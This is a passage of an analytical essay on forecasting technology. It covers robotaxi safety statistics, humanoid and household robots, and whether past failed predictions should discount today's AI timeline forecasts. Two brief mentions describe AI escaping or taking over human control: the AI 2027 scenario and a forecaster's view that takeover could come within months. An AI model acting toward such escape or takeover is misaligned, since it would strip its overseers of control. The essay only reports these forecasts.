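A small team can handle such requests if they arrive at different times. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 200 miles and ask for help once a day. That comes to about 42 requests an hour. If half of the cars asked within the same ten minutes, requests would arrive at about 70 times that rate, and an engineer who had looked only at the average would not have expected this. Waymo's helpers faced a surge on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but also to ask a person for confirmation occasionally. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked at once that the helpers fell behind. Stationary cars blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended the service.

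Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. That may fix this problem, but Brooks worries about an earthquake, which could also disable the mobile network and keep the helpers busy with their own safety. The cars also depend on people for more ordinary tasks. When a passenger leaves a door open, Waymo pays someone about $20 to go and close it.

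Tesla was far behind until 2026. Its service in Austin began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and an employee in each passenger seat. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that it was not on a path to becoming a real service, a judgement that now looks premature. Tesla has since reported 3.1 million miles with no supervisor in the car between 22 January and 18 October, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports that by mid-November the service ran around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida but still had human supervision in the San Francisco area.

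Tesla had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless operation in Texas by then, and Waymo 1,321. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Even if all of Tesla's were carrying passengers, they would be 0.15 per cent of the million Musk had promised for 2020. In December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* says it is unclear whether this included supervised driving.

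Zoox, owned by Amazon, uses a vehicle with no steering wheel. At the start of 2026 it offered free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and in March it was still planning to introduce paid ones.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Serious crashes are so rare that good driving over a few thousand miles reveals little about them. If crashes of some kind happen at a rate of λ per mile, independently of one another, the probability of driving *m* miles without one is

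*P* = e^(−λ*m*)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car does better than a given λ, its developers must drive far enough without a crash that a car with that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Setting *P* to 0.05 gives

*m* = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

About 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles of driving in the United States in 2024, so *m* is 3 divided by 0.000000012, or 250 million miles. The other human rates in the table come from the cities where Waymo compares its record with that of human drivers.

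| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which an airbag inflates | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND used this method to show that test driving alone could not prove such cars safe before they went into service. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than eleven years to cover 250 million miles. Each death raises the required mileage, whoever caused it, and two deaths raise it to about 525 million miles. Measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8 billion miles. Strictly speaking, a major software change restarts the count,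 because a different program drove the earlier miles.

The same formula helps explain why people who rode in the prototypes were so confident. If a car caused injuries 100 times as often as a human driver, it would have 377 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.377 per thousand. The probability of it driving a thousand miles without one would be e^(−0.377), or 69 per cent. Google's team could therefore have completed its ten routes in a car that was far too dangerous to sell.

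By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, while its cars had about three. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. These differences are much too large to be due to chance. At least two people had died in crashes involving its cars by the end of 2025, though other drivers seem to have caused both crashes. With those deaths counted, Waymo has not driven far enough to show whether its death rate is lower than the national rate. The national rate is only a rough standard, since it includes country roads and motorways.

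Waymo chose its own methods, but it publishes the data, and outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the exception among the four cities. The human drivers in Waymo's comparison include drunk and distracted ones, so a sober, careful driver would be harder to beat. The cars have also driven little in snow, and federal agencies are investigating how they behave around school buses.

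Tesla's evidence is thinner. It reported no injuries in its 3.1 million driverless miles, and estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes. By the rule above, its true rate of injury crashes is probably below one per million miles, about a third of the rate it estimated for human drivers. But human drivers would have caused only about 0.04 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths is almost no evidence of safety. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says that the taxis stay off motorways and that the median speed in 43 crash reports was about one mile an hour. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critical newsletter, counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest reports.

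### Household robots from Shakey to the Roomba

Shakey, the robot in the 1970 *Life* article, was the first mobile robot that could plan its own actions. Its developers worked on it from 1966 to 1972. In one demonstration, its operators told it to push a block off a platform that it could not climb. Shakey planned to use a ramp, pushed one against the platform, rolled up it and pushed the block off. Its planning program, STRIPS, had a list of possible actions, with the conditions each action required and the facts it would make true or false. The program searched for a sequence of actions leading from the current facts to the goal.

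Moravec later praised STRIPS, Shakey's planning program, as an example of how well machines could reason. But the team had made the rest of the job easy by giving Shakey plain walls, good lighting and large painted blocks whose edges its camera could find. Shakey also had no arm, so it didn't have to grasp anything. A kitchen contains transparent glasses, wet sponges and drawers that stick, so even a robot that could plan a meal perfectly might be unable to pick up the ingredients.

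Forecasters mostly overlooked this difficulty. In 1964 the British engineer Meredith Thring expected robots to take over routine housework within about twenty years. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov was more accurate that year, predicting that robots in 2014 would "neither be common nor very good". In the mid-2000s South Korea's government aimed to put a robot in every home by about 2020.

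Moravec knew well how hard perception and movement are, but the dates he predicted were also too early. In his book *Robot* (1999), he described four generations of general-purpose robots, each with a computer about as powerful as a particular animal's brain.

| Expected | Comparable brain | Expected ability | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | Moves around any home and does programmed chores | No general household robot; vacuum cleaners do one chore |
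| 2020 | Mouse | Learns on the job from success and failure | Experimental robots do this for particular tasks |
| 2030 | Monkey | Tries out actions in a simulation before performing them | Not yet due |
| 2040 | Human | Reasons and converses | Not yet due, but language models can do much of this without a body |

Moravec expected reasoning to come last, after robots had mastered chores and learned to model the world. Instead, programs that converse arrived before the robot he had forecast for 2010. He could have anticipated this from his own paradox. He based his schedule on the growth of computing power and the order of evolution, but machines did not need a lizard's abilities before they could talk.

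Progress on chores was slow. In 2010 researchers at Berkeley programmed a two-armed robot to fold towels it had never seen before. It succeeded 50 times in a row but averaged about 25 minutes per towel.

### The humanoid promises of 2024 to 2026

Forecasts for humanoid robots now resemble those made for self-driving cars ten years ago. In July 2024 Musk said Tesla would have useful humanoid robots working in its factories the next year. In January 2025 he expected to build several thousand by December. A year later he told investors the robot was still in the research phase and was not doing a significant amount of work in the factories.

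Other companies have put robots to work, though most of the numbers come from the companies themselves. Figure, a Californian company, says its robots worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina in 2025 and loaded over 90,000 metal parts. Agility Robotics says its robots had moved more than 100,000 containers in a warehouse in Georgia by November 2025. In both cases the robots repeated one task in a place prepared for them, which is much closer to traditional factory work than to housework.

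In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot. When the journalist Joanna Stern tried it, a remote operator controlled it throughout and needed about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. Brooks says all the companies' current plans for robots in customers' homes involve such operators. A Waymo drives about 200 miles between requests for human help, so one person can look after many cars, but a robot under constant remote control needs its own operator.

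One chief executive has predicted that his company's humanoids will be in 10 per cent of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. Manufacturers shipped roughly 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, by one industry estimate, many of them for research and entertainment. Even if all of these had gone to American homes, the number would have to quadruple every year for five years to reach that target. SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches grew by 38 per cent a year over eight years, which Brooks considers exceptionally fast for a complex technology. At that rate, 13,000 robots would become about 65,000 in five years.

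Many people in the industry are more cautious. Brooks quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 in which Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs the robot company Weave, said that humanoids were the right idea but the technology was not ready. He compared them to the Newton, Apple's unsuccessful handheld computer of the 1990s.

Safety is also a problem. Factory robots have a red button that cuts the power to their motors, but a humanoid that loses power while walking may fall on somebody. A robot twice as tall as another of the same shape has eight times the mass and falls from twice the height, so it falls with sixteen times the energy. Some manufacturers have therefore made lighter robots, but these are too weak to help an elderly person out of bed, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a humanoid at home. Brooks expects most successful "humanoids" to have wheels, and perhaps a different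 number of arms, such as one or three. If the meaning of "humanoid" changes as that of "self-driving" did, the companies may be able to claim success without delivering what they promised.

### Touch, data and reliability

Brooks built humanoid robots for decades, and his company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands with arms but no legs to factories. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that today's companies are collecting the wrong data. Many train neural networks on videos they record of people doing chores. But a video does not show how hard the fingers press or whether a glass is starting to slip, which a human hand detects with about 17,000 touch sensors. Brooks cited an experiment by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a woman took about seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. After her fingertips were numbed, she took about four times as long, although she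 could see and move as before.

This shows that touch matters a great deal to people, but she still lit the match. For many years, surgeons sewed up patients using remote-controlled robots that let them feel almost nothing, so they judged the force by how the tissue moved. A camera and a simple gripper may therefore be enough for more tasks than Brooks expects, as long as the program controlling them interprets images as well as a surgeon does.

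The roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, emphasised the amount of data in an article in *Science Robotics* in August 2025. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. The figure is easy to reproduce. A model might learn from 11 trillion words. Someone who read 240 words a minute without ever stopping would need

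11,000,000,000,000 / 240 = 46 billion minutes

or about 87,000 years. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence trained a well-known robot model on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which is a little over one year. Generalist AI, another company, reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours, or 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace it would still need about 1,500 years to close the gap.

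The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how many hours of reading are worth one hour of folding shirts. Robots can also practise in simulations, and a model that has already learned from text and pictures does not have to start from nothing. Goldberg recommended that companies use conventional engineering to build robots good enough to sell, and let the robots collect training data while they work. His examples were Waymo and a parcel-sorting company he had co-founded.

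People who expect robot models to improve as language models did can point to good recent results. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed one robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen in training, and another making espresso for 13 hours. Generalist AI reported that its models improved predictably with more data, the pattern that led language model companies to invest heavily. In a series of household challenges, Physical Intelligence's robot also learned to turn a sock inside out from about eight hours of data. If every new chore needed only eight hours of data, Goldberg's gap would matter much less.

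But these are the companies' own demonstrations, and a robot that succeeds at a chore 99 times in 100 may still be a nuisance. If it handles 200 objects a day, it will drop or misplace about two. In one of the challenges, the robot could not turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, a limit that more data could not overcome.

Operating a robot by remote control is one way to tell whether its hardware or its program is the problem. If a skilled operator can do a chore quickly through the robot's cameras and hands, the robot lacks only the right program. If the operator is also slow, as with NEO and the dishwasher, a better program may not help much until the robot has better hands or the operator has a better way to control them.

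Driving suggests that hands and data explain only part of the delay. A car has three main controls, for steering, power and braking, whereas Brooks counts around 80 joints in a humanoid. A car also needs no sense of touch, and people drive anyway, so a company can record as much driving as it can afford. Even so, it took 33 years to get from Dickmanns's van to a driverless taxi that the public could hail. Most of that time went into making the cars reliable in situations their designers had not foreseen. A household robot will need to become reliable in the same way. But a dropped plate is much less serious than a crash, so companies may be able to sell robots that make mistakes no one would accept from a car.

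## Whether past failures should discount today's forecasts

People who doubt that human-level AI is close often point to past predictions. Researchers have been predicting it since the 1950s and have missed every deadline so far, and driverless cars and household robots are late too. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class, and they use it to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out the same way. The doubters argue that if nearly all earlier predictions failed, we should discount new ones by giving them a lower probability or a later date.

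Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a probability by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of trials plus two. When Armstrong and Sotala studied their 95 forecasts, 15 had already failed and none had come true, so the rule gives the next one a chance of 1/17, or about 6 per cent. But all 15 failed because nobody had yet built such a machine, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. If another hundred people had made the same failed prediction, the rule would give less than 1 per cent, although AI would be no harder to build. Counting years of failed research therefore makes more sense than counting failed forecasts.

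### Counting failed years

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) uses past failures to estimate AI's yearly chance of success. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had succeeded. Success means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. Davidson assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, so each failed year lowers the estimate of that chance.

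By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year, and the probability of sixteen more failures is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or 80 per cent. That leaves a 20 per cent chance of success by 2036. But the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and 91 per cent within ten. Davidson thinks this is absurd, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. He therefore replaces the initial chance of 1/2 with a smaller one, 1/*N*. With his preferred setting for how fast failures should lower the estimate, the probability of success in the next *m* years, after *n* failed ones, is

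*P* = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

If *N* is 300, the chance of success between 2021 and 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 per cent.

If no existing system counts as a success, the number of failed years reaches 70 at the end of 2026. The table compares the formula's result for the next ten years with the result it would have given for the first ten.

| Assumed chance in the first year | Chance within ten years, before any failures | Chance within ten years, after 70 failures | Discount |
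|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% | 86% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% | 54% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% | 39% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 18% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 6% |

Seventy years of failure justify a large discount only for someone who expected quick success, as Simon did, because someone who always thought AI would take centuries has learned little from the fact that it hasn't arrived yet. Davidson similarly concludes that anyone who put the chance of success by 2036 much below 5 per cent must have relied mainly on their starting assumptions.

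That assumption is hard to justify. Davidson listed eleven ambitious technologies that scientists set out to develop and eventually did, in a median time of 75 years. To allow for having picked only successes, he cautiously estimated a 25 per cent chance of success in the first century, which gives 1/300 for the first year. Well-known mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170, and the rarity of inventions that transform work suggests less than 1/130. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and accepts anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of his method, notes that the choice of comparisons greatly affects the result.

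The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson tried counting each 1 per cent increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing used for the largest system. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials. His central estimate rose from 4 per cent to 8 per cent using research work and 15 per cent using computing. He combined the methods to reach a final estimate of 8 per cent by 2036, and considered anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible.

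The semi-informative priors method shows how much one can learn from failure alone, so a reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum copy of Epoch's explanation, is too harsh in calling it "useless" because no clear event counts as the first trial. A more serious weakness is that the method ignores what machines can already do. The person in isolation would give the same estimate whether the best program of 2026 could barely play checkers or could write most of a company's software. Davidson acknowledged this in 2021, when he thought it made his near-term estimates too high because existing systems were so far from the goal, but it could now make them too low.

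Forecasters who look at the evidence do better than Laplace's rule alone. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander cites an analysis of Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts. The site's combined forecasts scored 1.25 points better than the rule on all yes-or-no questions, and 0.88 points better on the 56 about AI. AI may be harder to predict than other subjects, or the site may have chosen harder questions about it.

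### Surveys and tournaments since 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at two leading conferences when machines would reach 32 milestones, and 352 of them replied. Alexander graded their median answers in 2023 and found that the dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. The researchers had predicted that a machine would write a high-school history essay in 2023, which he judged exactly right. Folding laundry and beating people at the video game Angry Birds were overdue.

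Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with about 740 researchers. This time nine milestones arrived sooner than the median answer and none arrived later. Programs had already reached some of them before the survey. For example, one beat top poker players in 2019, which the researchers did not expect until 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and, according to Alexander's judges, met five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

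Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a waiting time that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved back by three years. An answer of "in about six years" would have looked sensible in 2016 but not in 2022.

In 2023 he could not grade forecasts for milestones that were still far off, and two of those forecasts, made in 2016, now look much too late. The researchers had expected a machine to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a very hard American mathematics contest, in 2051. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. The researchers had also expected a machine to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model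 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Zvi was relaying the news and had not checked the proof. If the proof is correct, this milestone came forty years early, although a person shares the credit.

Open Philanthropy commissioned the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament in 2019, with prize money and 111 questions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. He checked whether the true values fell in the upper half of the range the forecasters considered possible about as often as in the lower half, as they should if the forecasters were unbiased. Across all the questions they did, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. The forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems,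 and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They were also slightly too optimistic about economic measures, though this could be chance.

Prieto doubts that all the questions were good measures of progress. Some were about supercomputers that scientists use mostly for simulations, and most came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT. The forecasters also did only slightly better than chance.

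In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a smaller contest to forecast how well programs would score on AI benchmarks. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best program then solved 6.9 per cent of them. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by June 2022 and just over 50 per cent by 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50 per cent in June 2022, so progress they had expected to take four years took less than one. Their forecasts were also too low for a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but slightly too high for recognising pictures altered to fool programs.

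A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers. For the four questions about AI, the table shows the probability each group gave to the outcome that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
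|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, the 57-subject exam | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models caused all four surprises, so the surprises count less against the forecasters than four independent ones would. The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as the machines actually did. A generally cautious or hopeful temperament cannot explain both kinds of error.

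The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The result still met the 2030 forecast about five years early.

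In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI models could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best model could then manage 1.5-hour tasks, and the median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

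### Forecasts by people with a stake

Executives and campaigners have stronger reasons than survey respondents to slant their forecasts. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. The forecast failed even at a company that sells a coding model and has strong reasons to use it. But by the company's own figures, the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast of little change would have been much further off than Amodei's, at least for Anthropic.

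OpenAI planned to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might fail completely to achieve the second goal. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the first. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the results, so outsiders can't easily tell how demanding the goal was.

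*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described how AI might automate its own development within about two years and then escape human control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the group. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, two years of the scenario's progress would take about three. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress, but its error was much smaller than Simon's, and the group published the estimate even though it counted against its own scenario.

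An outsider also graded *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) finds that three of the essay's eight main predictions are on track and that one is clearly wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fall behind. The other four are unresolved or not yet due.

Most forecasters who publish a record grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions for the coming year since 2018, marking 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. A score of 48 per cent could be good or bad depending on how surprising the predictions were, which the total does not measure.

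### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of predictions about cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review it every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in July 2026, he declared seven more correct or decided ahead of time, which left none open with a date before 2030. He now thinks he was, if anything, too optimistic. For example, he had said that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American sales before 2027, and in 2025 they were below 8.5 per cent.

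But a "no earlier than" prediction is easy to satisfy, because it comes true if the event happens late or never. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" next to every item would have an even better score without telling us anything. Only nine of the 43 items in Brooks's tables also have a latest date, which slow progress can prove wrong. One of those nine predictions, weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, has failed.

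Brooks's dates are more informative where other people were promising something sooner, because there he took a real risk of being wrong. In 2018, when car executives were promising driverless taxis for around 2020, he wrote that ten large American cities would not have them before 2025. Waymo served five in 2025, so he was right and the executives were wrong.

A bigger problem is that Brooks grades his own predictions. He had predicted that fifty of the hundred largest American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. When he declared this correct 18 months early, he agreed to count Waymo's cars even though people sometimes help them remotely. But he also says he wants to claim accuracy when companies deliver something that only resembles what they promised, and his first example is Waymo's use of remote helpers. The definition matters for another of his predictions, that no large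 American city would have a driverless taxi with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. If Waymo's cars count, he was wrong by eight years, because San Francisco has had such a service since 2024; otherwise he may still be right. Both definitions are reasonable, but a forecaster who grades his own predictions can choose between them after seeing what happened.

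Most of his list concerns machines that move through the world, so his success is a reason for caution about those machines. His early predictions about deep learning were mostly about what people would say. He predicted that the popular press would run stories by 2020 saying the era of deep learning was over. A few gloomy articles would make that prediction correct, even though deep learning's greatest successes were still to come.

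### Whether one discount can cover everything

The simplest discount would be to double every predicted wait. For the MATH benchmark, this would have moved the forecast date for a score of 50 per cent from 2025 to 2029, but AI reached that score in 2022. Doubling the forecasts researchers made in 2022 would have put milestones that ChatGPT met in three months eight to twenty years away. For Musk's million robotaxis, doubling would have extended his forecast from one year to two, which was far too little, since Tesla is still far short of that number after seven.

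Forecasts of products have failed in both directions. Driving, household robots and the replacement of radiologists all took longer than their promoters said. But in Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra reports that her 2025 predictions were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. This reverses the usual pattern, in which benchmarks improve quickly and practical use lags behind. Correcting for one year's errors can also make later forecasts worse. Someone who had learned from the surprises of 2022 to expect faster progress on every test would, like Cotra, have overestimated benchmark progress in 2025. The AI Futures Project's scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred that year.

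There are few scored forecasts about jobs to learn from. People with at most a year's experience made up 15 per cent of new hires at the largest technology companies in 2019. The share is now about 7 per cent, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects it to stay near that level until 2040. Nobody will be able to check most of that forecast for years.

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI until it arrives or the date passes. In the institute's tournament, accuracy about nearer events did not help show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Participants who did well on the short-term questions had much the same range of views about long-term risks, including risks from AI, as those who did badly. The long-term questions were about danger rather than dates, but they are the closest test available.

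Alexander argues against discounting expert forecasts. People who call forecasts unreliable usually assume the error runs in the direction that suits them, while the forecasters have often already considered bias in both directions. The researchers of 2022 knew the history of AI, and if they allowed for it in their forecasts, readers who discount those forecasts would be correcting for it twice. This is a good argument for not adjusting a survey's median, but it is weaker when the forecaster is an executive raising money, because his audience knows he has a specific reason to name an early date.

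### Present forecasts

In November 2026, many people moved their forecasts earlier after METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported on the pace of work inside Anthropic. According to Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Zvi thinks some people are overreacting and many others are only catching up with evidence they should have noticed months earlier. He also rejects the argument that past failures should discount today's forecasts, writing that "Past predictive failures are not what is important." That is too strong, because a forecaster's past failures are some evidence of how far to trust their methods.

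The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how unstable such dates can be. Its scenario put fully autonomous coding in 2027. By January 2026, HotNews.ro reports, the group had moved this to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from August, moved the group's dates slightly earlier. By November, according to Zvi, the group thought a system able to automate all AI research would more likely than not arrive in 2027.

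The table compares these dates with later ones. The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of questions as it stood on 26 July 2026. The 2023 survey is Grace's third and included 2,778 researchers.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026, according to Zvi | AI that can automate all AI research | More likely than not in 2027 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | The same | Below 50% for 2027; surprised if nothing close by the end of 2028 without a slowdown |
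| OpenAI's goal | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, easier question | AI that passes a Turing test and a college entrance exam and plays a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | AI that also answers expert questions, programs and assembles a model | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel, spring 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
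| Experts on the same panel | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The panel's dates are conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists, which makes them earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. The median expert gives that agreement an 80 per cent chance, so the conditional chance must reach 62.5 per cent (0.5/0.8) for the overall chance to be 50 per cent. The median expert puts the conditional chance at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent around 2057. The panel also answered before the reassessments of November.

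The wording of a survey can also influence the answers. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025) objects that even the "slow progress" scenario for 2030 in another of the panel's questions describes something close to human-level AI. A respondent who expected less had no scenario to choose. The last two rows of the table show a larger effect. Grace considers the two questions nearly the same, but their answers are 69 years apart, three times the gap between the AI Futures Project's date and the panel experts' date.
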